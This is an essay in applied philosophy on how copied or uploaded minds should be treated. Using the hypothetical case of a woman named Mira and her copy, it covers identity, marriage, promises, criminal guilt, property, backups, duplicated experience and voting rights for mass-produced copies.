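| Person as a type | Mira has the stronger claim | The copy, as the only token left |

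A court would have to rule before philosophers agree on a theory of personal identity. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view and 17% a biological one. Asked about a teleporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter, 38% leaned towards survival and 31% towards death.

Chalmers finds good arguments both for and against the copy being Mira. If the copy is not Mira when she survives the scan, it is hard to see how killing her could make it Mira. But if surgeons replaced 1% of her brain with circuits each month, she would plausibly survive each operation and still be Mira after 100 months. Surgeons could also do the same work in an hour, or all at once, and it is hard to say at what speed it would kill her.

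Wiley and Koene (2016) extend this second argument in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy*. They suppose that slow replacement, instant replacement and scanning all produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom, and argue that nobody would then have good grounds for saying that Mira survives one procedure and dies in another. If they are right, Tomas could not consistently regard his wife as alive after 100 monthly operations and dead after a scan. Chalmers thinks a pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages help preserve a person's identity, as they seem to preserve a ship's when a crew replaces it plank by plank.

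Walker imagines humanity discovering that an alien device has been vaporising everyone's body each night and building an exact replacement from new matter. On the bodily view, everybody alive is less than a day old. But Walker doubts that parents would refuse to look after their children because they themselves had only just come into existence, or that anyone would hand back a driving licence because it belonged to someone else. A defender of the bodily view could answer that people would carry on as before for convenience. Even so, the example suggests that people would let marriages and property pass to a new body as long as nobody else was claiming them.

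### Which individual, and how much it counts

Origin also matters in Saul Kripke's theory of identity. He asked whether Queen Elizabeth II could have had different parents. He could imagine her becoming a pauper, but he thought that "anything coming from a different origin would not be this object". If he was right, Mira could not have come out of a duplicating machine and her bodily duplicate could not have been born to her parents, so they are two individuals however alike they are.

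*An Identity Crisis in Philosophy* shows that many philosophers rely on the idea that a person could only have come from a particular sperm and egg, and argues that this idea has little support. When a doctor injects a sperm into an egg with a syringe, the syringe is part of the embryo's origin, but nobody thinks a different syringe would have produced a different child. Someone who says the particular sperm and egg are essential needs a reason that does not apply equally to the syringe.

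Kripke's thesis that nobody could have had a different origin does not show that a copy matters less than the original. Kripke said the same about a wooden table, which he thought could not have been made from a different block of wood, and a table has no moral status. Walker makes a similar point about substrate. Someone may hold that having a carbon body is part of who he is without holding that it makes him morally superior to anyone made of silicon.

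The difference between being a particular individual and having moral status becomes clearer if nobody knows who the original is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal identity describes a machine that scans whoever steps into one box and assembles a perfect duplicate in another. Two people wake in identical boxes, remembering the same life, and neither can tell whether she lived it or has just come into existence. Suppose Mira uses the machine and the technicians lose the record of which box was which. A court could not determine which woman owns Mira's flat, and might have to order them to sell it and split the money, but it would still know that nobody may torture either of them.

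Like an identical twin, the copy can matter as much as Mira without having any right to the flat or to Tomas. On the views that count the copy as Mira, it can say that it signed the deed, but the dispute is then about identity, not about how much the copy matters.

### May the husband refuse the copy?

The copy would probably miss Tomas more than the flat. According to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, loving someone partly means valuing your relationship with them. Tomas has a reason to love Mira because she is his wife and they have spent years together. Her kindness and bad puns may have attracted him, but they cannot be his whole reason, or he would have just as much reason to love the copy and more reason to love any woman who was kinder and funnier. Christopher Grau similarly connects love with a shared history and argues that a person we love is irreplaceable.

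The copy could accept all of this and say that it shares the history too. It remembers the wedding, the year Tomas was out of work and the argument about the sofa. From its point of view, it was married when it went in for the scan and had no husband when it woke up. Whether the events it remembers belong to its own marriage depends on which theory in the table is correct, but its love for Tomas is real under any of them.

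Tomas can refuse the copy without settling any of this, because nobody has a right to be loved. Marriage may entitle Mira to financial support or a share of their property, but he can leave even her without first showing that she has low moral status. He can likewise turn the copy away without thinking that it counts for less than his wife. But he would wrong the copy if he mocked its grief as a trick of the software, or let it go on hoping for years because he enjoyed being adored.

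Tomas has more to decide if the scan kills Mira. Parfit (1987) imagines telling his Replica that he is dying, and the Replica reassures him that it will look after his children and write the book he had planned. Perhaps his friends will never know the difference. Parfit thought it was rational for the dying person to find this comforting, but Tomas is the one left behind. If the copy hid what it was, he could not decide whether to mourn Mira, carry on with the copy as his wife or get to know it as somebody new. Grau's view suggests that he would lose something if he simply carried on, since a replacement for Mira is not Mira. If Parfit is right, he would lose less than he fears. It would be cruel to tell him that he must accept the copy because it has all her qualities.

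Other relationships are easier to share. Petra can have lunch with Mira on Saturday and talk to the copy on Sunday, and Mira's mother might come to love both. Petra and Mira's mother are also free to refuse, but they do not have to give up one to keep the other.

### The promise to Petra

Suppose Mira promises to tutor Petra's daughter in chemistry and is then copied. Petra wants her daughter to pass, and one good tutor is enough. If Mira gives the lessons, she has kept the promise, and Petra cannot demand a second course from the copy. If Mira breaks her leg, the copy has a good reason to step in, since it knows that Petra is counting on someone and it can do the job. It is less clear whether the copy would break its own promise by refusing. On the bodily view, it never made the promise, but on the psychological views that count both as Mira, it did.

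A promise to keep a secret is different. If Petra once told Mira in confidence that she was planning to leave her husband, both Mira and the copy now know. The copy must not tell him, even though it only came into existence on Monday. Petra's claim to confidentiality covers anyone who has the secret because Mira was trusted with it. A doctor's new secretary likewise must respect the confidences in the files, although she never spoke to the patients.

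Parfit (1973) held that a promise binds a person less as their psychological links to the person who made it weaken. The copy's links to last week's Mira are as strong as present-day Mira's, so on this view the copy is as bound as she is, at least at first. After thirty years, the copy in the computer and Mira in the flat might both be bound much less.

### Whether the copy is a thief

Suppose the school checks its accounts and calls the police. The copy remembers putting the envelope in its bag. John Locke thought people are responsible only for acts their consciousness reaches back to, which usually means acts they remember. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) describes Joseph Butler's 1736 objection that people can remember only what they themselves did. Remembering a theft may therefore show that someone is the thief, but it cannot make her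 the thief. Later philosophers introduced the idea of quasi-memory, which is caused in the right way by an experience that need not be one's own. If surgeons gave Mira another person's memory of walking in Antarctica, she would quasi-remember the cold without having been there. The copy might quasi-remember the theft in the same way.

The same entry has an example that makes the copy look guilty. A criminal's cerebrum, the part of the brain that carries most of his psychology, is moved into another body. The man who wakes up remembers the crime and looks forward to getting away with it, and it is hard to believe he deserves no punishment. But the criminal's old body is in a vegetative state, so there is nobody else to punish. In Mira's case there is somebody else, because the woman who took the money is at home with Tomas.

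Gurba (2023) explains in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?* that Eric Olson and David Shoemaker think moral responsibility does not depend on numerical identity, or being the same individual. On a view like Olson's, the woman at home could be the only Mira, and the copy could still share the blame because it inherited her psychology. Gurba disagrees and argues that any account of what makes us the same individual has ethical implications.

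*Does Division Multiply Desert?* considers the rival principle that a person deserves punishment for an act only if she is the person who did it. Its title points to a difficulty for the view that the copy inherits the guilt. Suppose the theft deserves six months in prison. If Mira and the copy each deserve six months, the scan has doubled the punishment that the theft deserves. Mira and 100 copies would together deserve more than 50 years for the same £2,000. If they divide the six months among themselves instead, Mira can reduce her sentence to less than two days by having herself copied 100 times. Punishing only Mira avoids both results.

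This solution isn't available if the scan kills her. Walker imagines two inventors, McCoy and Hatfield, who hate each other. McCoy believes that he would survive in a replica. If the law identifies people by their bodies, he can kill Hatfield and then step into a replicating machine that destroys his body. The law would then treat McCoy as dead and his replica as a new person who has done nothing wrong. Walker concludes that society would be safer if the law identified people by their psychology, so that the replica would be held responsible for the murder.

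Deterrence is a good reason to punish a replica made to escape justice, but it does not show that the replica deserves to suffer. This reason is also much weaker if Mira died in a scan unrelated to the theft. If the copy took over her savings, it would be fair to make it repay the £2,000, since an ordinary heir might have to. Sending it to prison would be harder to justify. Parfit thought that weaker links to one's past self could reduce what one deserves, but the copy's links to Mira are as strong as such links ever get. *D. Parfit's Reductionism's Challenges to Criminal Law Theories* argues that the main theories of criminal law could accept identity in degrees, though it rejects Parfit's denial that anyone can deserve punishment. A court might therefore accept that the copy was partly answerable without having to treat it exactly like Mira.

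Even if the copy deserves no punishment for Mira's theft, the theft is still evidence about the copy's character. The copy is as tempted by unguarded cash as Mira was on Monday, so a school that hired it would be sensible to have someone else look after the trip fund.

### When the original keeps everything

While Mira is alive, there are good reasons to leave her with the flat and the marriage. The law could go further and let the original always keep everything. This might just be a way to respect what the original did and bought, but it could also be a way to keep copies in a lower position.

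The comparison with a twin is less helpful here. A twin grows up with a birth certificate, a bedroom and schoolfriends of her own, so she is no worse off for having no share in her sister's flat. The copy has all the needs of an adult, but every home and bank account it remembers is in Mira's name. If the law only upholds Mira's ownership, the copy has no money, no papers and no computer to run on once the engineers want theirs back.

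A rule about inheritance can also exclude a group without naming it. After Black men won the vote in the United States, several Southern states introduced literacy tests but exempted men who could vote before the late 1860s, along with their descendants. These "grandfather clauses" did not mention race, but almost all the men they exempted were white. A law that required a birth certificate to rent a room, open a bank account or take a job could exclude copies in the same way.

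If Mira keeps her flat after being copied because she bought it, the copy should still be free to earn wages and buy a flat of its own. A law that bars copies from owning any flat has a different basis, because it would exclude the copy no matter who had bought Mira's. States give abandoned babies a name and a guardian, and many give refugees papers and somewhere to stay. A state that did this for them but not for the copy could not justify the difference by saying that the copy owns no property, because an abandoned baby owns none either.

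A court might also send the copy to prison because it has the thief's mind, and then keep it out of the flat because it has a different body. This could be consistent, since blame might depend on psychology and ownership on legal acts. But the court would also have to consider psychology when that helped the copy, because a judge who considers it only when it hurts the copy is probably not applying a theory of identity. Suppose a drunk driver injured Mira last year and owes her compensation for her nightmares. The copy has the nightmares too. If it inherits her guilt because it has her mind, it is hard to see why it should get nothing for the harm to that mind.

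### What a fair division would leave the copy

A fair division need not give the copy half of everything. Suppose Mira has £200,000 in savings and is about to be duplicated. She knows that both women will wake up remembering whatever she decides, and that neither will know at first which of them is the original. If the original keeps everything, the duplicate will have nothing. If Mira sets aside £50,000 for the duplicate, the original will still have £150,000, and the duplicate can pay rent while she looks for work. Either woman, not yet knowing which she was, would have good reason to be glad of the £50,000. She might prefer an equal split, but if the money were tied up in the flat, Tomas, who did not ask for the duplication, could lose his home.

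The copy can have some things without taking them from Mira, such as duplicates of her letters and photographs. It should also be able to use her teaching certificate as evidence of its abilities, or at worst take a short test to get its own. The certificate exists mainly to assure schools that someone knows the subject and can handle a class, and the copy can do both as well as Mira. For the same reason, someone in Walker's example who discovers that he is a day old should still be able to teach, even though a degree takes years to earn. A long-service bonus is different because it rewards the years of work, and Mira did that work.

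The copy also needs its own name and identity papers that give Monday as the day it began. Without them it could hardly sign a lease or report a crime. Separate papers would also help Mira by keeping the copy's debts apart from hers.

Custom would settle some of this over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on identity and ethics describes Marya Schechtman's view of a person who divides into two. If division were rare, she thinks, the survivors would still be people like us, but spouses, banks and employers would treat them so differently from the person who divided that neither would count as the same person. If it happened all the time, people would live very differently, and our ideas about identity might no longer apply to them. The survivors might then know from custom what to expect from a bank or a husband. The first copies will have no such customs, and they will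 need help before anyone has worked out the rules.

### What the makers owe

Since makers have special duties to those they create, the people who made the copy should provide most of this help. If Mira ordered the copy, the £50,000 should come from her. If a company secretly copied her from a hospital scan, the company should pay, and she should not have to give up anything. The company might also owe her compensation, since it has shared all her secrets with a stranger. If the makers have disappeared or gone bankrupt, the state should provide the help instead, as it does for abandoned children.

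Makers also have a duty to get Mira's consent before they start the scan, but her consent covers only what happens to her. Suppose she signs a contract saying that whoever wakes up in the computer will work for the company for ten years without pay. On the bodily view, the copy never signed anything. Even if the copy counts as Mira, a decent court would not hold anyone to a contract that sold them into servitude. The copy may remember signing and thinking that the terms were reasonable, but it is entitled to change its mind.

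The makers should also think about whom they copy and when. A copy of a happily married woman will wake up in love with a man who may not want the copy, and a copy of a young mother will wake up wanting to hold a baby who is with someone else. The makers can predict this grief, so they cannot treat it as bad luck. They might wait, choose someone with fewer ties, or at least ask Tomas in advance whether he would be willing to talk to the copy. They should tell the copy what it is as soon as it wakes, before it tries to go home.

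A maker might answer these demands with an argument based on Kripke's thesis. Philosophers often assume that an act harms someone only if that person would otherwise have been better off. As *An Identity Crisis in Philosophy* explains, it then seems to follow that nobody can be harmed by having the parents they have, because they would not have existed with other parents. The engineers could likewise argue that they did the copy no harm by making it a copy of Mira, because it could not have existed as anything else.

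Even if this is right, it excuses only the copying. The engineers could have made the very same copy and also given it a bank account, papers and a year's space on a server. Without these things the copy is worse off than it would have been, and Kripke's thesis does not excuse that. If the engineers cannot afford to provide for a hundred copies, they should make fewer.

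## Backups, large numbers of copies and votes

Engineers who can copy a mind can also replace a copy they lose. Suppose the company that runs Mira's scanned copy as a chemistry tutor saves its state every midnight. At nine one morning an employee deletes the tutor by mistake, and an hour later he restarts it from the saved file. The tutor has lost only its memories from after midnight. Most people would think the employee had been careless, but few would call him a killer. People would call him one if he had caused the death of Mira's neighbour, who has no backup. The existence of a backup therefore seems to be a reason to take less care with copies than with originals, and it doesn't depend on what copies are made of, whether they have souls or whether they are conscious.

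### Property damage or murder

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, turns this reaction into a moral rule. He asks whether his ideas about physics and free will would lead him to shoot a humanoid robot pleading for its life. He answers that he opposes the "irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts, perspectives, adaptations, or ideas", except possibly by their owner. In his view, destroying something is worse the more valuable it is, the longer it took to create and the harder it is to replace. Aaronson thinks this explains why murder, hunting a species to extinction and burning the Library of Alexandria are wrong.

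Under this rule, deleting one copy of a mind is at worst like damaging property if other copies exist, because someone can restore it from them. Deleting the last copy is murder, because it deprives society of knowledge and experience that nobody can replace. Aaronson sees it as a great advantage that the rule doesn't require anyone to find out whether the copy was conscious.

Aaronson also gives a reason why human beings may differ from programs. He thinks that even a program that talked like a person would go back to looking "crude and automaton-like" if engineers could read its code, trace each step and copy it. Perhaps nobody can do this to a brain. Under the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no machine can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. If human choices depend on such states, no scanner could capture everything that matters. He explores this idea at length but remains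 sceptical.

If the idea is right, nobody could make the copy Mira's case assumes, one that matches her in every situation. If it is wrong, engineers could back up both Mira and her copy. Aaronson imagines a climber who makes a backup before a dangerous trip. Suppose Mira does this, a rival pushes her off the mountain, and technicians build her a new body and restore her mind from the file. By Aaronson's rule, the rival has destroyed only a body and a few days of memories.

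| | Made as a copy? | Can someone restore them? | Killing them, by Aaronson's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira's neighbour | No | No | Murder |
| Mira, with a backup | No | Yes | At worst like damage to property |
| The tutor, with a backup | Yes | Yes | At worst like damage to property |
| The last copy of someone who has died | Yes | No | Murder |

So even if the rule is correct, it does not rank copies below originals. Mira and the tutor get the same protection as long as both have backups, and the last copy of a dead person gets more protection than either.

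The verdict in Mira's case is also a reason to doubt the rule. A jury would hardly acquit her rival because Mira had a backup. Mira was terrified as she fell, and whether she survived depends on which theory of personal identity is right. Whether the tutor survived its deletion also depends on this, and the fact that it began as a copy doesn't help settle the question.

Aaronson's rule measures what the rest of society loses, so Kamm's point that she would not be replaceable to herself applies here too. The rule also allows some cruelty. Someone could torture the tutor all morning and then restore it from the midnight file. Society would lose only the tutor's memory of the morning, which nobody would want to keep. Aaronson could add a rule against cruelty, but then he would need to know which beings can suffer, which is the question he hoped to avoid.

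Having readable code doesn't threaten the tutor's status either. To know exactly what the tutor will say at noon, engineers would probably have to run its program ahead of time. Aaronson himself argues that there is no practical way to tell a perfect predictor of someone from a second copy of them. If so, engineers who predict the tutor's scream have made another mind that screams, and they haven't shown that the first scream was without feeling. He also notes that if people were not predictable at all, it would make no sense to speak of their character.

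Aaronson asks whether destroying the backups would be murder, suicide or neither if the climber comes home safely and the backups have become an expensive nuisance. It matters whether anyone has run them. A file that has sat on a disk since the scan has had no experiences of its own and does not notice its deletion, but a backup that someone woke up a month ago may have made a friend and begun to learn Italian, and can object to being deleted.

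### What a spare copy changes

Schwitzgebel and Garza consider a similar argument against the rights of AIs, which they call the objection from duplicability. According to this objection, AIs might not deserve equal concern because they would not have fragile, unique lives like ours. They reply that people could presumably also create AIs as unique and fragile as human beings. Some possible AIs would then still be like us in every relevant respect, which is enough for their main argument. But this reply doesn't answer the objection in the case of the tutor, which is easy to duplicate.

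Schwitzgebel and Garza therefore also consider beings that are not unique. Suppose one being splits into five, each with full memories of life before the split, and someone kills one of the five after ten minutes. They concede that this seems less of a tragedy than the death of a single being that never split. They suggest that this might affect who should take on risky tasks, especially if the being can plan the split in advance.

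This seems right, but it does not favour the original. Imagine that Mira splits into five to fight a fire, and one of them must go back inside to turn off the gas. Whichever one dies, four others will remember almost everything she knew. That might make it easier for one of them to volunteer, and it would be a reason to draw lots, but not to exempt the Mira whose body is oldest. Nor would it justify forcing one of them to go in, because each has her own body that could burn.

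The ability to make copies can also make a death worse. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare an eighty-year-old woman who can expect ten more years with an artificial twin who can expect a thousand. The twin's death is arguably the greater tragedy, and it may be greater still if she could have split into a thousand travellers on their way to settle another star. Schwitzgebel and Garza find no general reason to value the lives of AIs less than human lives.

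Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe another way in which easy replacement could strengthen a copy's claims. A company could delete an adult digital mind and immediately start a newer version, and economic pressure might lead it to do this very often. Huge numbers of minds could then die young despite being able to live long. If such an early death is a serious misfortune, these minds would have an especially strong claim to help.

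### Copies that run in step

The tutor lost nine hours when the employee restored it. It would have lost less if a second computer had been running the same program from the same starting point, with identical inputs. The two tutors would have had the same thoughts at the same moments. It is unclear whether switching one of them off would have destroyed anything of value.

In *Quantity of Experience*, Bostrom asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences (Duplication) or share one (Unification). He defends Duplication partly on ethical grounds. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, which removes that reason not to do it. Bostrom also finds it farfetched that torturing someone would be any less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed elsewhere.

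The universe may be infinite, in which case chance would almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere. If Unification were also true, nobody could add to the pain in the universe, because every possible pain would occur whatever people did. Under Unification, Mira's brain might also start producing experiences at 10.32 one evening, when it entered a state no other brain was ever in, and stop two minutes later. Bostrom thinks it is much more reasonable to accept that two brains have two experiences.

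Bostrom then asks when one stream of experience becomes two. In his example, a computer made of copper wire runs a conscious program. An engineer pictures a plane running lengthwise through every wire and component, slides a sheet of insulation along the plane, and carries the two halves to different rooms. Picturing the plane changes nothing, and carrying the halves apart only moves two circuits that already work separately. So the second stream must begin when the insulation goes in, because each half could then respond independently to a different input. If the engineer insulates only part of the machine, perhaps only part of the experience doubles. Bostrom concludes that the number of identical experiences need not be a whole number.

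A thought experiment by Wei Dai, in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, makes it tempting to count such copies only once. You learn that you and everyone else live in a simulation, and that 100 identical simulations are running in step on separate computers. The organisation that maintains them is nearly out of money. It can keep one simulation running for certain, or it can gamble the money for a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of surviving simulations is the same:

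Keep one: 1 × 1 = 1

Gamble: 0.01 × 100 = 1

Someone who adds up the value of each life should therefore be indifferent. Wei Dai would keep the one, and guesses that most people would too. If 99 identical extras add no value, keeping one is a hundred times better than the gamble, because it guarantees that everyone's life continues somewhere. Wei Dai calls this intuition "identical copy immortality" and admits having no theory that explains it.

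The intuition that identical extra copies add nothing is much weaker when the lives are bad. Suppose everyone in the 100 simulations is in agony, and the organisation can stop 99 of the simulations but not the last. If the intuition is right, stopping the 99 does no good. That is hard to believe, though one commenter on the post regarded synchronised copies under torture as one individual in two places.

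Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, notes that even if each copy has its own experiences, one can doubt that repeating a good life adds as much value as creating a different one. Kent imagines Alice, Bob and others, all aged 21 and about to die of a disease that has spared their brains. Technicians can scan them and let them live on in sealed computers, where nobody will observe them. They can run one life for each of *N* people, or run Alice's life *N* times, identical down to every random event. If each life has value *V*, the total is *NV* either way, and the second plan is probably cheaper because it needs only one scan.

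Kent has a persistent intuition that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people. He calls the view that repeats are worth less "replication inferiority", and the view that they are worth nothing extra "replication futility". He might be happy to be promised another year of life in a simulation, but he would feel little added gratitude on hearing that the same year would run again elsewhere. He also suggests that it may be unjust to give Alice all the lives when Bob and the others could have had one each. This reason holds even if every Alice counts in full, because Bob is dying and nobody has helped him.

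The intuition that an exact repeat of a life adds no value is hard to limit to exact repeats. Suppose small glitches make a patch of colour look slightly different to each Alice. That can hardly turn a worthless repeat into a life of full value, so Kent infers that nearly identical lives must also add little value. This raises the question of whether some people alive today are similar enough to count for less. Kent suggests that it may be wise to treat any two existing human lives as too different for the question to arise, though he is less sure about worker ants.

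None of this gives anyone a reason to hurt a copy. Suppose two tutors are having identical experiences until someone torments one of them. Their experiences then differ, so even someone who accepts Unification must agree that one tutor feels a pain the other does not. Replication futility is about whether to create or continue a repeated life, so it is a poor reason to be indifferent to a copy who is already suffering.

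In the real world, copies would rarely stay identical. The two tutors do so only while their programs are deterministic and their inputs match exactly. If they teach in different homes, their inputs will differ, for example when only one pupil asks about acids. Another reader of Wei Dai's post pointed out that the problem goes away if the copies may diverge.

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expected that people who copied themselves at many times would produce "a zoo of entities", some nearly identical and others only distantly alike. Two copies become less able to replace each other the longer they live apart, and a backup from before the split would eventually be little more to them than a record of their past.

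### The voter who made 2,000 copies

In an election, the number of copies can matter more than how alike they are. Suppose a town has 1,000 voters, and one of them, Viktor, makes 2,000 scanned copies of himself a week before polling day. Two-thirds of the town's 3,000 adults now think almost exactly as he does. The result depends on which rule the town adopts for voting by copies.

| Rule | Votes for Viktor and his copies together | Votes for each of them | Votes for the other 999 |
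|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 2,001 | 1 | 999 |
| They divide Viktor's vote equally | 1 | About 0.0005 | 999 |
| Only Viktor votes | 1 | 1 for Viktor, 0 for each copy | 999 |
| Viktor may make only two copies, and all of them vote | 3 | 1 | 999 |

With one vote each, Viktor's clan can win every town election. If the town shares £1 million a month equally among its adults, the copies' arrival also cuts each person's payment from £1,000 to about £333. A scanned copy might live comfortably on that, but Mira's neighbour could not. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if digital minds multiply quickly and all qualify for a universal basic income, an equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. Dividing the money by need might not protect humans either, because the energy that keeps one person alive for a month might run ten digital minds for a year.

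In 1994, Hanson expected wages in some professions to fall close to the lowest wage any one person would accept, since that person could keep copying herself until she had filled the jobs. He thought "one man, one vote" might need substantial changes. He also remarked that a large family of copies could easily choose someone to represent it in a legislature.

Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a being that can merge as well as split, which they call a fission-fusion monster. It is one AI on 31 October and splits into a million on 1 November, each of whom claims unemployment benefit and receives a cookie. They all vote on 2 November and merge again the next day. The merged being has a million cookies, and its candidate has won the election. Any system that gives equal shares to separate individuals can be exploited this way if individuals can choose how many of them there are.

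### Dividing one person's vote

The forum post *3. Uploading* proposes to count only the original biological person. If uploading destroys the brain, the upload inherits that person's vote and human rights. If the upload makes further copies, they must all share one vote, one set of rights and "one unit of moral worth", as must the original if still alive. The proposal is meant to satisfy the human sense of fairness. The post also insists that uploads would want what humans want and must not become slaves or second-class citizens.

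The proposal has advantages when applied to votes. Viktor gains nothing by copying himself, and neither does the fission-fusion monster. The living original also bears part of the burden, so the proposal does not simply favour originals over copies.

Dividing one person's share among all the copies works much less well for moral worth. Suppose a company secretly copies Mira from a hospital scan. By this rule she would matter half as much as before, although nothing about her had changed. The post also counts systems trained on data about a person, so an imitation of Mira could take a share of her moral worth even if it felt nothing. If Viktor and his 2,000 copies all broke their legs, their combined pain would count for no more than one person's pain from a broken leg.

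Giving copies equal votes differs from giving their pain equal weight, because a vote is a share of power over other people. If 2,000 newcomers each receive a full vote, the other 999 voters lose most of their influence. But treating a copy's injured leg as seriously as anyone else's does not make a neighbour's leg matter less. The neighbour may wait longer for a doctor, but that is a reason to train more doctors or make fewer copies.

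### Whether the limits discriminate by origin

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, very tentatively suggest that equal moral status need not always mean equal treatment. One of their examples is illegally mass-produced copies. They allow that the law might give these copies less political power than similar minds that came about in another way, to reduce the incentive to make such copies and limit the consequences if someone does.

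Limiting the copies' votes treats them differently because of their origin, and it resembles the Louisiana rule that burdened children in order to influence their parents. But Louise Levy's children took nothing from anyone when they asked to sue over her death, whereas Viktor's copies would take control of the town if they all voted. The limit protects the other voters directly, even if it deters nobody from making copies. It is therefore better justified than Louisiana's rule, but only while the copies could take over.

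Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing such rules by asking whether people would accept them for humans with the same abilities. They imagine humans who could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would almost certainly limit how fast anyone could do this, perhaps through quotas or by making parents post a bond large enough to support each child. If humans could duplicate themselves at will, societies would probably change their constitutions so that nobody could win elections that way, perhaps by making the creator share a vote with the duplicates. Rules that people would accept for themselves in these circumstances may also be fair to digital minds.

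A rule that no copy may ever vote fails this test. If Mira has one bodily duplicate, the two of them have 2 votes out of 1,001, which threatens nobody, yet the rule would disenfranchise the duplicate for life. The rule also would not stop a company from designing 2,000 new minds, none of them copies, that are all fiercely loyal to one party. Being a copy is neither necessary nor sufficient for the danger Bostrom and Shulman describe, which is the mass production of minds that "reliably support any cause".

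### Fewer votes or fewer copies

Bostrom and Shulman think a society that can mass-produce such minds must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate how people create them. If Viktor's town divided his vote, 2,001 of its 3,000 adults would share a thousandth of the voting power. They would have to obey laws they had almost no say in, including laws about when someone may switch them off. The arrangement might suit employers, because a large workforce with hardly any votes would struggle to demand better wages. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass".

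Limiting how many copies people may make puts the burden on the makers. Viktor loses some freedom, but everyone who already exists keeps a full vote. But a quota for each person is not enough. If everyone, including copies, may make ten new adults a decade, Viktor's clan can grow from 1 to 11, then 121, then 1,331 after thirty years. It would outnumber the other 999 people unless they also made copies.

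The town could instead issue a fixed number of permits. Suppose it issues ten in the first year and chooses the winners by lot, giving every adult, copy or not, the same chance. If all the winners use their permits, Viktor's clan will on average remain a thousandth of the population. Winners could not sell their permits, because the richest clan would buy them. Each winner would also post a bond, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest, to cover a server for a scanned copy, or rent and food for a bodily duplicate.

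Such a rule would apply equally to everyone if it covered all ways of producing adults quickly, including designing minds that are not copies of anyone. It would not need to cover ordinary births, because a baby waits many years for a vote and no parents can have 2,000 babies in a week. If somebody built the machine that turned garden waste into babies, the town would have to limit its use too.

Enforcement would be hard, because anyone with enough computing power could make copies in private. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to know what happens on any hardware that can run a mind, including privately owned hardware. To protect privacy, they suggest digital inspectors that would forget everything except whether someone had broken the law. Many people would still find this intrusive, and some people who make copies would evade it.

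If the town discovers that Viktor has already made his 2,000 copies, it can fine him and make him pay for their upkeep, but it can't justly delete them. They need doctors and courts as much as anyone else does. No rule for their votes is perfect, because letting them all vote immediately would give Viktor control of the town, while never letting them vote would leave a third of the population ruling the rest permanently. The town might reserve a quarter of the council's seats for them for twenty years and then give each of them an ordinary vote. By then some of them would probably vote against Viktor. If he had instead built 2,000 loyal minds that weren't copies of him, the town should offer them the same terms.
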